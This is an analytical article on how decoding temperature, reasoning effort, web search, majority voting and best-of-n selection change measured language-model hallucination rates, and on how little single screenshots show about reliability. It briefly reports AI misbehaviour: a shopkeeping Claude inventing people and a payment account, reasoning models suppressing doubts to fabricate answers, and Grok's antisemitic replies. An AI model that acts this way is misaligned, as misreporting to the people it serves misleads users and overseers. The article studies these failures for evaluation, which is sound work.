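At temperature 0.7, a common setting, roughly 70% of the errors persisted. Adding top-p at 0.9 changed the figures by less than one percentage point. At higher temperatures, fewer of the errors persisted, but the correct answer seldom replaced them. These errors resemble question B, except that the most likely answer is much more probable. If a false one-token answer has a probability of 0.95 and the only alternative has 0.05, the software will pick the false one 81% of the time at temperature 2.

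The paper is inconsistent about what the persistence figure counts. In some places it is the share of errors that recur, and in others the share of newly drawn answers that repeat the error. The first reading is more likely. A three-token answer with an average token probability of 0.95 has a probability of 0.95³, or 86%, at temperature 1, so a figure that counted individual answers should be near or above 86% at that temperature, not 44%. The figure probably counts errors that recurred in all or most of the ten draws. If so, a single new draw would repeat the wrong answer more often than the table's figure.

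By design, the experiment included only the most persistent errors. Only about a tenth of these models' wrong answers met the 0.95 threshold, and the paper's counts of them differ between tables. Less confident errors presumably change more often when resampled. Both models are also small, so the percentages may not apply to larger ones.

Still, randomness cannot fully explain fabrication, because Huang and colleagues found all of the persistent errors at temperature zero, where the software makes no random draws.

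### Above temperature 1

Temperatures above 1 make unlikely tokens more probable than they are in the model's own distribution. Each token gains only a little probability, but these gains can add up because vocabularies are large. The models that Huang and colleagues studied have vocabularies of between 32,768 and 151,936 tokens.

Suppose the right next token has a probability of 0.99 at temperature 1, and the remaining 0.01 is spread evenly over 100,000 unsuitable ones. The chance of drawing an unsuitable token is then 1% at temperature 1, but 29% at 1.3 and about 0.001% at 0.7. Real probabilities are not spread so evenly, so the increase would usually be smaller. But a reply of several hundred tokens gives many chances to draw an unsuitable one, and the model has to continue from any mistake it makes.

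Raising the temperature is more likely to produce gibberish than a plausible false answer. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) reports the two outcomes separately for 13 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. Between temperatures 0.7 and 1.3, the share of replies that hit the output limit or contained no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points in six models and moved by at most 11 points in the other seven. In the six models, completed wrong answers became less common or stayed at the same level.

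Grading can make this gibberish look like ordinary errors. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, incoherent text usually contains a number, and the study's grading program counted it as the model's answer. The same breakdown therefore counted as a wrong answer on GSM8K but an unreadable one on MMLU-Pro. An evaluator measuring hallucination at high temperatures would need to separate incoherent output from coherent wrong answers before drawing conclusions about fabrication.

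The temperature at which replies break down varies. In the consumer-choice experiment in *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), a model's responses became erratic and nonsensical only above 1.8. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) cites earlier research that found models' behaviour changed abruptly at certain temperatures instead of declining gradually. Testing a model at 1.0 and 1.2 may therefore reveal little about how it behaves at 1.4.

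Strong preferences can persist even at high temperatures. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick numbers at random and found that they heavily favoured a few. Varying the temperature from 0 to 2, or changing top-p or top-k, did not correct this in Qwen3 models. At temperatures from 2.5 to 10, the choices were still biased and many replies no longer followed the required format. The task did not test factual accuracy, but the results are another reason to doubt that a high temperature would stop a model from giving a false answer it strongly favours.

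Top-p sampling can prevent much of the gibberish, depending on when the software applies it. In the example with 100,000 unsuitable tokens, applying top-p at 0.95 before the temperature would leave only the right token. If the software raised the temperature to 1.3 first, the right token's probability would fall to 71%. Top-p would then keep most of the unsuitable tokens to reach 95%, and the chance of drawing one would still be about 26%. Two evaluators could therefore report the same temperature and top-p but get very different text because their software applies the two settings in a different order.

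These studies mostly measure coherence, choice or task accuracy, and those that name their models used open-weight ones or Google's Gemini. They don't establish how often a leading commercial model fabricates facts above temperature 1. Outside evaluators can no longer test this for several commercial models.

### Models with a fixed temperature

Fan and colleagues intended to run HalluHard at temperature 0 to limit random variation, but could not for every model. They could not set the temperature for OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. They could for Gemini 3, but Google strongly recommends leaving it at the default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, especially on complex mathematical and reasoning tasks. Roig also found looping at lower temperatures in open-weight models. The HalluHard ranking therefore mixes models at temperature 0 with models at their defaults.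 This probably moved the averages by less than a point, judging by the two models that Fan and colleagues tested at several temperatures.

Anthropic has restricted sampling settings in steps. Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, accepted a temperature or a top-p value but not both, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes*. Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k, according to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same change for Claude 5 Sonnet.

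Requests that still include a temperature seem to be handled differently depending on how they reach the model. A developer's forum post, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, reports that Opus 4.7 returns an error for any non-default value. According to OpenRouter's documentation, its service ignores the setting. An evaluator who requests temperature 0 through OpenRouter would therefore get normal replies, with no sign that the setting was ignored, and could publish the results as a test at temperature 0.

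## Do reasoning effort, web search and choosing among several answers change the rate?

GPT-5.2 does not accept a temperature setting, but evaluators can choose how long it reasons and whether it can search the web. On HalluHard, the benchmark of multi-turn conversations with citations, reasoning effort and web search each changed at least one model's hallucination rate by more than 15 percentage points, while temperature changed the averages by less than half a point. Evaluators can also draw several answers to a question and report only one, which can change the published rate without changing the model's individual replies.

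### Turning reasoning on and turning it up

Fan and colleagues tested two models at several levels of reasoning effort on HalluHard's legal questions, without search.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate | Claims extracted | Different sources cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 46.4% | 1,267 | 647 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 28.8% | 1,449 | 798 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 33.5% | 1,472 | 882 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 25.7% | 1,477 | 920 |
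| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 46.2% | 1,184 | 734 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Medium | 44.7% | 1,389 | 895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 44.8% | 1,454 | 1,073 |

Most of GPT-5.2's improvement came from turning reasoning on at all. After that, more effort didn't consistently help, and medium effort was 4.7 points worse than low. That difference may be chance, since GLM-4.7's legal rate moved by 4.8 points between temperatures on the same benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 hardly changed, but its lowest setting still involves some reasoning, so the table doesn't show how it would do without any.

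The average benefit was also smaller than the benefit on legal questions. Across all four subjects, medium reasoning effort lowered GPT-5.2's average rate from 58.8% to 53.8%, though its rate on medical questions rose slightly. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its non-reasoning counterpart (76.8% against 75.8%).

More effort also produced longer answers, and each added claim can be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 cited 46% more sources at high effort than at low. Its hallucination rate fell by 1.4 points, but the number of hallucinated claims implied by the table rose from about 547 to 651. The true increase is probably larger, because Fan and colleagues took at most five claims from each response.

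A per-claim rate does not show that answers with more claims are more likely to contain an error. If each claim has an independent 10% chance of being false, an answer with five claims has a 41% chance of containing at least one false claim, and an answer with ten has a 65% chance.

An experiment on GPT-5.5 avoids the problem by fixing the length of the answer. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) asked the model for 20 relevant references for each of 1,000 papers, without search. They looked for each reference in bibliographic databases. High effort raised the verified share from 78.3% to 84.8%, and the share with no acceptable match fell from 12.4% to 6.8%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in the verified share is 5.8 to 7.3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

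The model may have improved by choosing safer references rather than recalling the same ones more accurately, since only 37% of the low-effort references appeared again in the high-effort lists. The test checks only whether a publication can be found, so a verified reference could still be irrelevant to the paper.

### Why more thinking can mean more wrong answers

Longer reasoning often led to more wrong answers on short factual questions. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) had 14 reasoning models answer from memory and counted wrong answers as a share of all questions. On SimpleQA, raising reasoning effort from low to high increased that share by about 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, 15 for GPT-5-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. Accuracy mostly stayed flat or stopped rising after medium effort.

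gpt-oss-20b made more errors at high effort because it attempted more questions. For 95% of its new wrong answers, it had abstained on the same question at low effort. Grok-3 mini's hallucination rate instead fell by 4.4 points at high effort, and it abstained on 93% of the questions it no longer answered wrongly.

In one reasoning trace about when a researcher received an honour, gpt-oss-20b started with "maybe in 2005", made up supporting details, and concluded with fair confidence that the year was 2005, which was wrong. At low effort, it had considered a few possibilities and abstained.

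Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why accuracy stops rising. Without search, reasoning can only rework what the trained model already contains. Write *A* for the correct answer, *R* for the model's final answer, *M* for the trained model and *c* for the question. Then

$$I(A; R \mid c) \;\leq\; I(A; M \mid c)$$

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. However long the model reasons, its answer can't reveal more about the truth than the model itself does. If the model contains nothing about a fact with *m* equally likely answers, a standard result called Fano's inequality limits its accuracy:

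$$\Pr(R \neq A) \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{\log 2}{\log m}$$

For a birthday, *m* is 365 and the model must fail at least 88% of the time. A blind guess would fail 99.7% of the time, so the bound is loose. Abstentions count as failures, so the theorem limits how often the model can answer correctly but doesn't determine whether it fails by fabricating a date or by abstaining.

Under this argument, reasoning could also help when a model has stored a fact but doesn't retrieve it immediately. Zhao and colleagues compared models on SimpleQA at a low reasoning level and with reasoning either off or at a minimal setting that produced none. The abstention figures below are what remains after subtracting right and wrong answers from the total.

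| Model | Reasoning | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Off | 20.1% | 24.5% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5 | On | 41.4% | 14.9% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 12.6% | 29.1% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 22.4% | 48.1% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 3.8% | 77.1% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 3.3% | 30.0% | 66.7% |

With reasoning on, GPT-5 retrieved many more facts. Qwen3-8B retrieved no more but abstained far more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash mainly answered more often, and the share of its attempted answers that were wrong barely changed, from about 70% without reasoning to 68% with it. Claude Sonnet 4's wrong answers also increased, but only with reasoning on did its prompt include an instruction to use the entire allowance of thinking tokens.

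A low hallucination rate at low effort can also result from a tight token limit. When Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 256 thinking tokens for a question about a bond payment, the limit cut off its reasoning and it abstained. With 512 tokens, it finished reasoning and gave a confident wrong answer.

Recall also seems to level off at the highest effort settings in current models. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 68% accuracy on AA-Omniscience with maximum effort and 67% at the next setting down.

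### Models trained to reason

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that reasoning reduces abstention, but their main comparison tests the effect of training, not of an effort setting. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary chat models they were built from. On questions that call for abstention, the reasoning models' abstention was lower by an average of 24%.

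The benchmark combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg/kg, without stating the dog's weight. Others are mathematics problems with the background deleted, and the reasoning models often invented the missing figures. These questions have no stored answer to retrieve, so extra reasoning can't help as it helped GPT-5 on SimpleQA.

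Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward used in training is responsible. Developers often train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, where a model must give a definite answer to earn a reward. Results from Tülu 3, an open model with a published version from each training stage, offer some support. Abstention mostly improved during the earlier stages, then fell after the stage that used this kind of reward. This is more direct evidence for Kalai and colleagues' scoring argument than their review of benchmarks, because it compares the same model before and after such training.

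The models' working often contained doubts that the final answers left out, so a grader who read only the answers would miss them. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain.

Kirichenko and colleagues found less uniform results when they varied the amount of reasoning. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, while abstention stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. Changing the effort setting on OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

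Newer studies also disagree about whether reasoning makes models abstain more or less. Fan and colleagues found that, on their short questions about obscure and invented items, GPT-5.2 abstained more with reasoning on, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which asks questions about videos, found that reasoning raised abstention on unanswerable questions by 4 to 13 points in one model family and lowered it in a Qwen model. The paper attributes the difference to how developers trained the reasoning. In *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), which asks about invented concepts such as "entermolecule chemistry", reasoning models often abstained less than smaller general-purpose ones.

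Reasoning effort made little difference in *HalluWorld* (2026), which scores answers against a controlled reference world. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate was 4.8% to 5.0% at every effort setting, including none. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 7.2% without thinking and 7.7% to 8.1% with it. The increase came mostly from causal questions, where its rate rose from 19.7% to 27.1% at maximum effort.

These results are compatible if reasoning affects both how many facts a model retrieves and how likely it is to answer rather than abstain. Retrieval matters most for questions with a stored answer, such as Mobini and colleagues' requests for references, while the tendency to answer, which depends on the model's training, matters most for unanswerable questions. An evaluator therefore can't predict how higher effort will affect a new model from an older model's results, and results from two early-2025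 models don't establish that reasoning reduces abstention in general.

### Web search

Web search gives a model information it doesn't contain, so the theoretical limit no longer applies. On HalluHard, search had a larger and more consistent effect on the hallucination rate than reasoning effort did, though with exceptions.

| Subject | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
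|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

With search, Opus 4.5 gave about 20 more hallucinated responses out of 600 on coding. Roughly two-thirds of the increase came from one programming language, Elixir, and the rate for R did not change. GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse on legal questions with search. Both increases are small enough to be chance, but search brought no visible benefit in either case.

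On research questions, web search reduced the share of claims with a non-existent or wrongly described reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. Claims that the cited source did not support remained common, at 51.6% and 29.5% respectively. The models could not open PDFs, and many research papers are available mainly in that format. GPT-5.2 retrieved more research papers, while Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedic sources, which probably explains part of the gap between them.

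Some of the improvement may come from better citations rather than more accurate claims. A model working from memory can state a true fact but cite the wrong paper for it, which HalluHard counts as a hallucination. With search, the model can cite the page it has just read.

Models with search make few errors on easier questions. Fan and colleagues cite a SimpleQA accuracy of 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with search. About 3% of the benchmark's questions are faulty, so this score is close to the highest achievable.

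Search also changes the effect of extra reasoning. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini 200 questions about hard-to-find information. With a search tool, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

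A model may not use the tools it has. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents on data tasks, GPT-5.5 at low effort used no tool on 96% and 98% of the tasks in two benchmarks. Higher effort changed this only a little. On one of the benchmarks, its accuracy at high effort was 49% when it used a tool and 20% when it didn't, although it may have used tools on easier tasks. GPT-5.4, by contrast, skipped its tools only when reasoning was off. An evaluation "with search" can therefore contain many answers from memory, which can only be detected by counting the actual searches.

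### Voting and consistency checks

In majority voting, an evaluator collects several answers from a model to the same question and reports the most common one. Suppose a bridge opened in 1931, and the model's ten answers about its opening year are distributed in one of these two ways.

| Case | Ten answers | Wrong answers | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors | 1931 four times; 1926, 1928, 1929, 1933, 1935 and 1938 once each | 6 of 10 | 1931, correct |
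| Repeated error | 1934 seven times; 1931 twice; 1929 once | 8 of 10 | 1934, wrong |

In the first case, most replies are false, but they differ from one another, so none of them wins the vote. In the second, the model's most common false answer outvotes the two correct ones. If the same proportions held over many draws, voting would cut the error rate from 60% to nearly zero in the first case and raise it from 80% to nearly 100% in the second.

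Voting and a low temperature both favour the model's more probable outputs, but voting compares complete answers rather than single tokens, so the two can differ on whether the model abstains. In the earlier example, the model abstains 45% of the time and otherwise spreads its guesses over several dates. Greedy decoding produced a false date, whereas a vote over complete replies would choose the abstention.

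Something similar probably happened when Zhao and colleagues increased the number of samples from 1 to 15. Hallucination rates fell for all five models, by 8 points for GPT-5-mini, while accuracy barely changed for most. When voting removed a wrong answer on SimpleQA, it replaced it with an abstention 74% of the time for GPT-5-mini and 97% for Qwen3-8B. On another benchmark, however, two-thirds of the errors removed for Gemini 2.5 Flash became correct answers.

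A consistency check uses the same repeated draws to decide whether to trust an answer. One common measure, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and computes

$$SE = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of answers in group *k*. Ten answers with the same meaning score zero, and more disagreement gives a higher score. The scattered case above scores 1.75 and the repeated error 0.80. A check that flags high scores would therefore treat the question that voting gets right as the more suspicious of the two.

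Models often repeat the same hallucination when sampled several times. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) usually drew ten answers per question at temperature 1. Among the questions that models answered with a hallucination, the share on which all the answers had the same meaning ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on financial summaries. Semantic entropy is zero in those cases, so it doesn't detect the hallucination.

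The 99% may overstate the agreement, because Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by a text-similarity threshold that two summaries can easily meet even when they differ in one figure. On GPT-5.4's financial summaries, standard semantic entropy scored 0.49 at separating hallucinated from sound answers, where 0.5 is chance. A measure that kept finer differences in similarity scored 0.75, so the answers evidently varied in ways that the grouping missed.

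### What a best-of-n score describes

In best-of-*n* selection, the evaluator draws *n* answers and a judge or scoring program picks the best. Suppose a model never abstains and gives a correct answer 20% of the time on every question. With ten independent draws and a perfect selector, the chance that at least one is correct is

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^{10} = 0.89$$

The hallucination rate falls from 80% to 11%, but someone who asks once still receives a false answer 80% of the time.

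A reader can't calculate the single-reply rate from the best-of-*n* score either. A second model might be right 40% of the time on half the questions and never on the other half. Its single replies would also be correct 20% of the time on average, but its best-of-ten score would be about 50%, because extra draws don't help on questions it always gets wrong.

Both scores assume a perfect selector, which in practice requires the answer key. Users don't have the key, so their selector must identify the true answer without it, and one that favours specific, confident replies may choose a fabrication over an abstention. Suppose a model fabricates in 10% of its replies to each question and abstains in the rest. Ten independent draws have a 65% chance of containing at least one fabrication, so a selector that always chose fabrications over abstentions would raise the hallucination rate from 10%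 to 65%.

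## What can a single example show about a model's reliability?

If a screenshot of a chatbot inventing a real person's birthday is genuine, it proves that the chatbot can fabricate a birthday. It is little evidence of how often this happens, because the rate also depends on the replies nobody posted. A person who tries out a chatbot all evening and posts its silliest answer is selecting, just like an evaluator who draws ten replies and publishes the best one.

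### How selection weakens an example

Suppose a model fabricates answers to either 2% or 40% of a large set of questions, and an evaluator considers the two rates equally likely. The evaluator picks one question at random, asks it once, and gets a fabricated answer. This result is 20 times as likely at the 40% rate as at the 2% rate (0.40/0.02), so the probability of the 40% rate rises from 50% to about 95%.

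The ratio is this large only because the two rates are so far apart. The same fabricated answer is just twice as likely at a rate of 40% as at 20%, and twice as likely at 80% as at 40%. So even a randomly chosen example gives only a rough idea of the rate.

Suppose someone asks a model *n* questions and shows a fabricated answer if there is one. If the questions are independent and the model's fabrication rate is *r*, the chance of finding at least one fabrication is $1 - (1-r)^n$, as with best-of-*n* selection. For two models with different fabrication rates, the ratio between these chances shrinks toward 1 as *n* grows.

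| Questions tried | Chance of finding a fabrication at a 2% rate | Chance at a 40% rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 40% | 20 |
| 5 | 10% | 92% | 9.6 |
| 20 | 33% | over 99.9% | 3.0 |
| 100 | 87% | over 99.9% | 1.15 |

If someone searched 100 questions to find the example, it raises the probability of the 40% rate from 50% to only 54%. Almost anyone who searches that many questions will find a hallucination, whichever model they have.

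Reporting the number of attempts can reverse the conclusion. If the person adds that the other 99 answers contained no fabrications, the evidence strongly favours the 2% rate over the 40% rate. The chance of exactly one fabrication in 100 answers is 27% if the rate is 2% and practically zero if it is 40%.

A posted example can be a selected one even if nobody searched for it. If a million people each ask a model one question, and it fabricates 0.1% of its answers, about a thousand people will have a fabrication to post and the rest will have nothing worth posting. Each of the thousand could truthfully say that it happened on the first try, but their followers would still be seeing a selected example.

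A good answer is weaker evidence, because both models give one most of the time. A good answer to a random question favours the 2% rate over the 40% rate by 98 to 60, or about 1.6 to 1. An answer picked because it was good doesn't provide even that much evidence. A product demonstration needs only one good answer, and a model that fabricates 95% of its answers still has a 99% chance of getting at least one right in 100 attempts.

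Readers can also over-interpret a success that nobody cherry-picked. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) gave many models the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus", at temperature 0 where possible, and checked the replies against his own life. Thirteen models made no factual errors, and he concludes that they "did not hallucinate at all". That is true of those 13 replies, but a model that makes an error in half of its biographies of little-known people would still have an even chance of writing one without errors. Reply length also matters. GPT-5-nano, one of the thirteen, wrote the shortest reply, while gpt-oss-20b made the most errors and wrote the longest, which was about eight times as long.

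### Three wrong birthdays

Kalai and colleagues open their 2025 paper with an example in which they asked DeepSeek-V3, "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday? If you know, just respond with DD-MM." They asked three times through the DeepSeek app on 11 May 2025, and the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three answers were wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

The example shows that telling a model to answer only if it knows does not always prevent fabrication. The permission to abstain was weak, though, because the prompt specified a format for the date but no wording for "I don't know". The three different dates suggest that the model was guessing, since a model that had learned a wrong date from a mistaken web page would more likely have repeated that date.

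Three attempts are some evidence about this question. If the model abstained on it half the time, it would give a date on all three attempts only one time in eight. But all three attempts concern one person's birthday, so they don't measure how often DeepSeek-V3 invents birthdays or other facts. The researchers chose the example to introduce an argument, and chose a fact that a model was unlikely to know.

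Asking the same question more times would not fix this. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, again with the words "if you know". It answered 2 or 3 every time, although there is only one. This is good evidence that the model gets this question wrong, but it doesn't show how the model would do on another word. The question also tests counting, so the results are not evidence about missing facts.

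Examples lose details when people retell them. In OpenAI's announcement of the paper, Kalai and colleagues attribute the three birthdays to "a widely used chatbot". The announcement leaves out the model's name, the date and the instruction to answer only if the model knew the answer. Without that instruction, the example no longer shows how the model responded when it was allowed to abstain, which was the most informative thing about it.

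The announcement also reports that the chatbot invented three titles for Kalai's dissertation. The paper's table lists one wrong title each from GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama, none of which searched the web. These may be separate tests, but if they are the same one, the announcement wrongly attributes three models' errors to a single chatbot.

### GPT-3 and the nonsense questions

An exchange that began in 2020 shows that a striking failure and a striking success can both mislead. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), the programmer Kevin Lacker tried out GPT-3, an early OpenAI model that continued whatever text it received. He began each session with OpenAI's suggested default prompt, five ordinary questions with correct answers. When he then asked nonsense questions, GPT-3 answered that the sun has one eye and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. Lacker concluded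 that the model couldn't call a question nonsense or say "I don't know".

The replies proved that GPT-3 could accept nonsense after that prompt, but not that it was unable to reject nonsense, because another prompt might get it to do so. All five worked examples in the prompt had confident answers, which set a pattern of never abstaining. Lacker himself warned that GPT-3's behaviour could change drastically with different prompts.

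Nick Cammarata of OpenAI then added a line to the prompt telling GPT-3 to answer normal questions and reply "yo be real" to nonsense, along with two examples of nonsense questions. With this prompt, GPT-3 rejected questions it had previously answered. According to *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, a blog post about the exchange, Cammarata said he hadn't tried many prompts and might have got lucky. His result showed that GPT-3 could reject nonsense, but not how reliably it would do so.

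The blogger therefore ran a larger test, with more worked examples and the temperature at 0. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. These counts are much more informative than either set of screenshots, but they also involve some selection. GPT-3 first rejected a question about how a hard drive works. The blogger noticed that both worked examples beginning with "How" were nonsense, added two sensible ones, and counted the second attempt. The 36 questions also exclude a later group of eight sensible questions, including "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?", that resembled the nonsense examples in the prompt. GPT-3 wrongly rejected six of them.

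Davis (2022) suspected that prompts of this kind taught GPT-3 to separate ordinary questions from unusual ones, rather than sense from nonsense. He tested this with a prompt that also allowed "I don't know", and published every example he ran with it. GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when he asked whether any Dutch landscape paintings are within a mile of a hot dog stand, although the question is meaningful. It replied "I don't know" to some easy questions, including whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*.

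Davis also asked GPT-3 some of the questions using an earlier prompt that didn't mention "I don't know". With this prompt, GPT-3 gave wrong answers to the questions it had abstained on. He judged its sorting of questions better than chance but "certainly not reliable", and noted that his sample was very small.

GPT-3 is long out of date, and these replies are not evidence about current chat models. But people still often draw general conclusions about a model from individual replies. GPT-3 accepted nonsense for some combinations of question and prompt and rejected it for others, so neither "GPT-3 accepts nonsense" nor "GPT-3 rejects nonsense" was true of the model in general.

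### What a viral screenshot leaves out

A fake screenshot proves nothing about a model. In April 2026, posts claimed that McDonald's customer-service assistant would debug Python code for anyone who asked. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* quotes an unnamed source as saying that an internal investigation found no evidence of this and that the images were believed to be fraudulent. Many of the posts used the same image, so the number of posts did not strengthen the evidence.

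A genuine screenshot may not show which model replied. On 7 August 2025, shortly after GPT-5 became available, the sociologist Kieran Healy posted that he had asked it about the word "blueberry" and that ChatGPT had insisted the word contains three b's. Sherwood News quoted his post. Other users who asked got inconsistent results.

One likely reason is that ChatGPT had begun to choose a model for each question automatically. OpenAI had also removed the menu that let users choose one themselves, according to the newsletter *17 August 2025* (2025). Two people could type the same question into "GPT-5" and get replies from different models. Even the same model could have given different answers because of random sampling. Healy's post could therefore be accurate even if other users got correct answers, but it didn't show how often ChatGPT got the question wrong.

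Hidden instructions can also affect a model's replies. The system prompts that one hobbyist got popular chatbots to reveal are 2,300 to 27,000 words long, according to in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»* (2026), a Greek news report. After Grok produced antisemitic replies in July 2025, its developer, xAI, removed a system prompt line that told it not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The removal suggests that xAI thought the line contributed to the replies, but it doesn't prove that it did. A screenshot of one of those replies would have shown the user's message but not the system prompt.

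A user's past conversations can also affect the reply. In autumn 2026, TikTok users jokingly told ChatGPT that they were about to delete the app, then shared its emotional farewells. The News International's *ChatGPT's 'fake goodbye' trend goes viral* (2026) reports that one repost passed 14 million views. ChatGPT built each farewell from dates, events and habits it had stored about that user, so another person could type the same words and get a different reply. Some viewers took the best-known video literally until its creator explained that it was part of a trend.

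The farewells are elicited examples, meaning that someone chose prompts or settings to produce the behaviour shown. An elicited example can be genuine and still mislead people who assume the behaviour was spontaneous.

The same problem was more serious on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents (models that act through software with some independence) that opened in January 2026. Screenshots of agents claiming consciousness, founding a religion and declaring hostility to humanity spread widely as signs of emerging machine intelligence. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, examined whether people had prompted them. Agents on the forum normally wake at regular intervals of four hours or more, whereas a person can tell an agent to post at any time. Li therefore measured how irregular each account's posting was:

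$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps between posts}}{\text{average gap}}$$

An account that posts every four hours, give or take an hour, has a coefficient of variation of about 0.25. Li classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as influenced by humans. None of the six viral phenomena in the study began with a clearly autonomous agent, and four showed signs of human involvement. Li also cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several of the most viral screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never appeared on the forum.

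Li's evidence is indirect. An unreliable server could also make posting irregular. Accounts that posted irregularly were also no more likely than regular ones to post content with signs of human involvement, such as promotional language. The study gives good reason to doubt that the viral posts were spontaneous, but it can't prove that a person prompted any particular one.

### What examples are good for

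A single example can disprove a claim that something never happens. If a company advertised that its chatbot never invents a source, one real case would refute the claim, however long someone had searched for it. But an example selected this way is weaker evidence of how often the chatbot invents sources.

Examples also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. In 2025, Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee called Sarah and claimed to have visited the Simpsons' home address to sign a contract. The next morning, it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

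Anthropic concluded from the episode that models can be unpredictable over long tasks, but did not treat it as evidence of how often such behaviour occurs. It admitted that it didn't know what had triggered the behaviour, and declined to predict from one example that the future economy would be full of AI agents with identity crises. This is a reasonable use of a single case, because it gives researchers something to investigate. They could repeat the task many times, remove one feature of the set-up at a time, and count how often the problem recurs.

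Standard tests are also bad at catching rare failures. If a model makes a certain dangerous error in one reply out of 100,000, a test with 1,000 questions has only about a 1% chance of producing it, but a service that sends a million replies a day would make it about ten times. User reports may be the only way to discover the error.

A single severe failure may justify action before anyone knows the failure rate. For a time, Anthropic's shopkeeping model gave customers a made-up account for their payments. A shop owner wouldn't need to know how often this happened before correcting the payment details and preventing the model from changing them.

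A lawsuit against OpenAI shows both how much one fabrication can matter and the limits of a single example. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real legal case, and the output falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued in 2023, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the suit as apparently the first of its kind.

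The court considered the circumstances of ChatGPT's reply as well as its words. According to the legal blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Riehl had seen repeated warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and knew within 90 minutes that it had made up the accusation. Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a model it knew would hallucinate. The court rejected this argument because it would make a developer liable for any mistaken output, however much care it had taken, which is not the standard for negligence. The court also found that Walters had offered no evidence of the procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used. The fabricated accusation proved that ChatGPT had made an error, but one reply could not show whether OpenAI's procedures were careful enough.

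### Questions to ask of a screenshot or figure

- Is the output genuine? A link to the full conversation is better evidence than an image, and a hundred copies of one image are no better than the original.
- What did the model receive before the part shown? Earlier messages, a system prompt, stored memories or a prefill may have shaped the reply.
- Which model produced it, through which app or API, and on what date? A product's name may cover several models.
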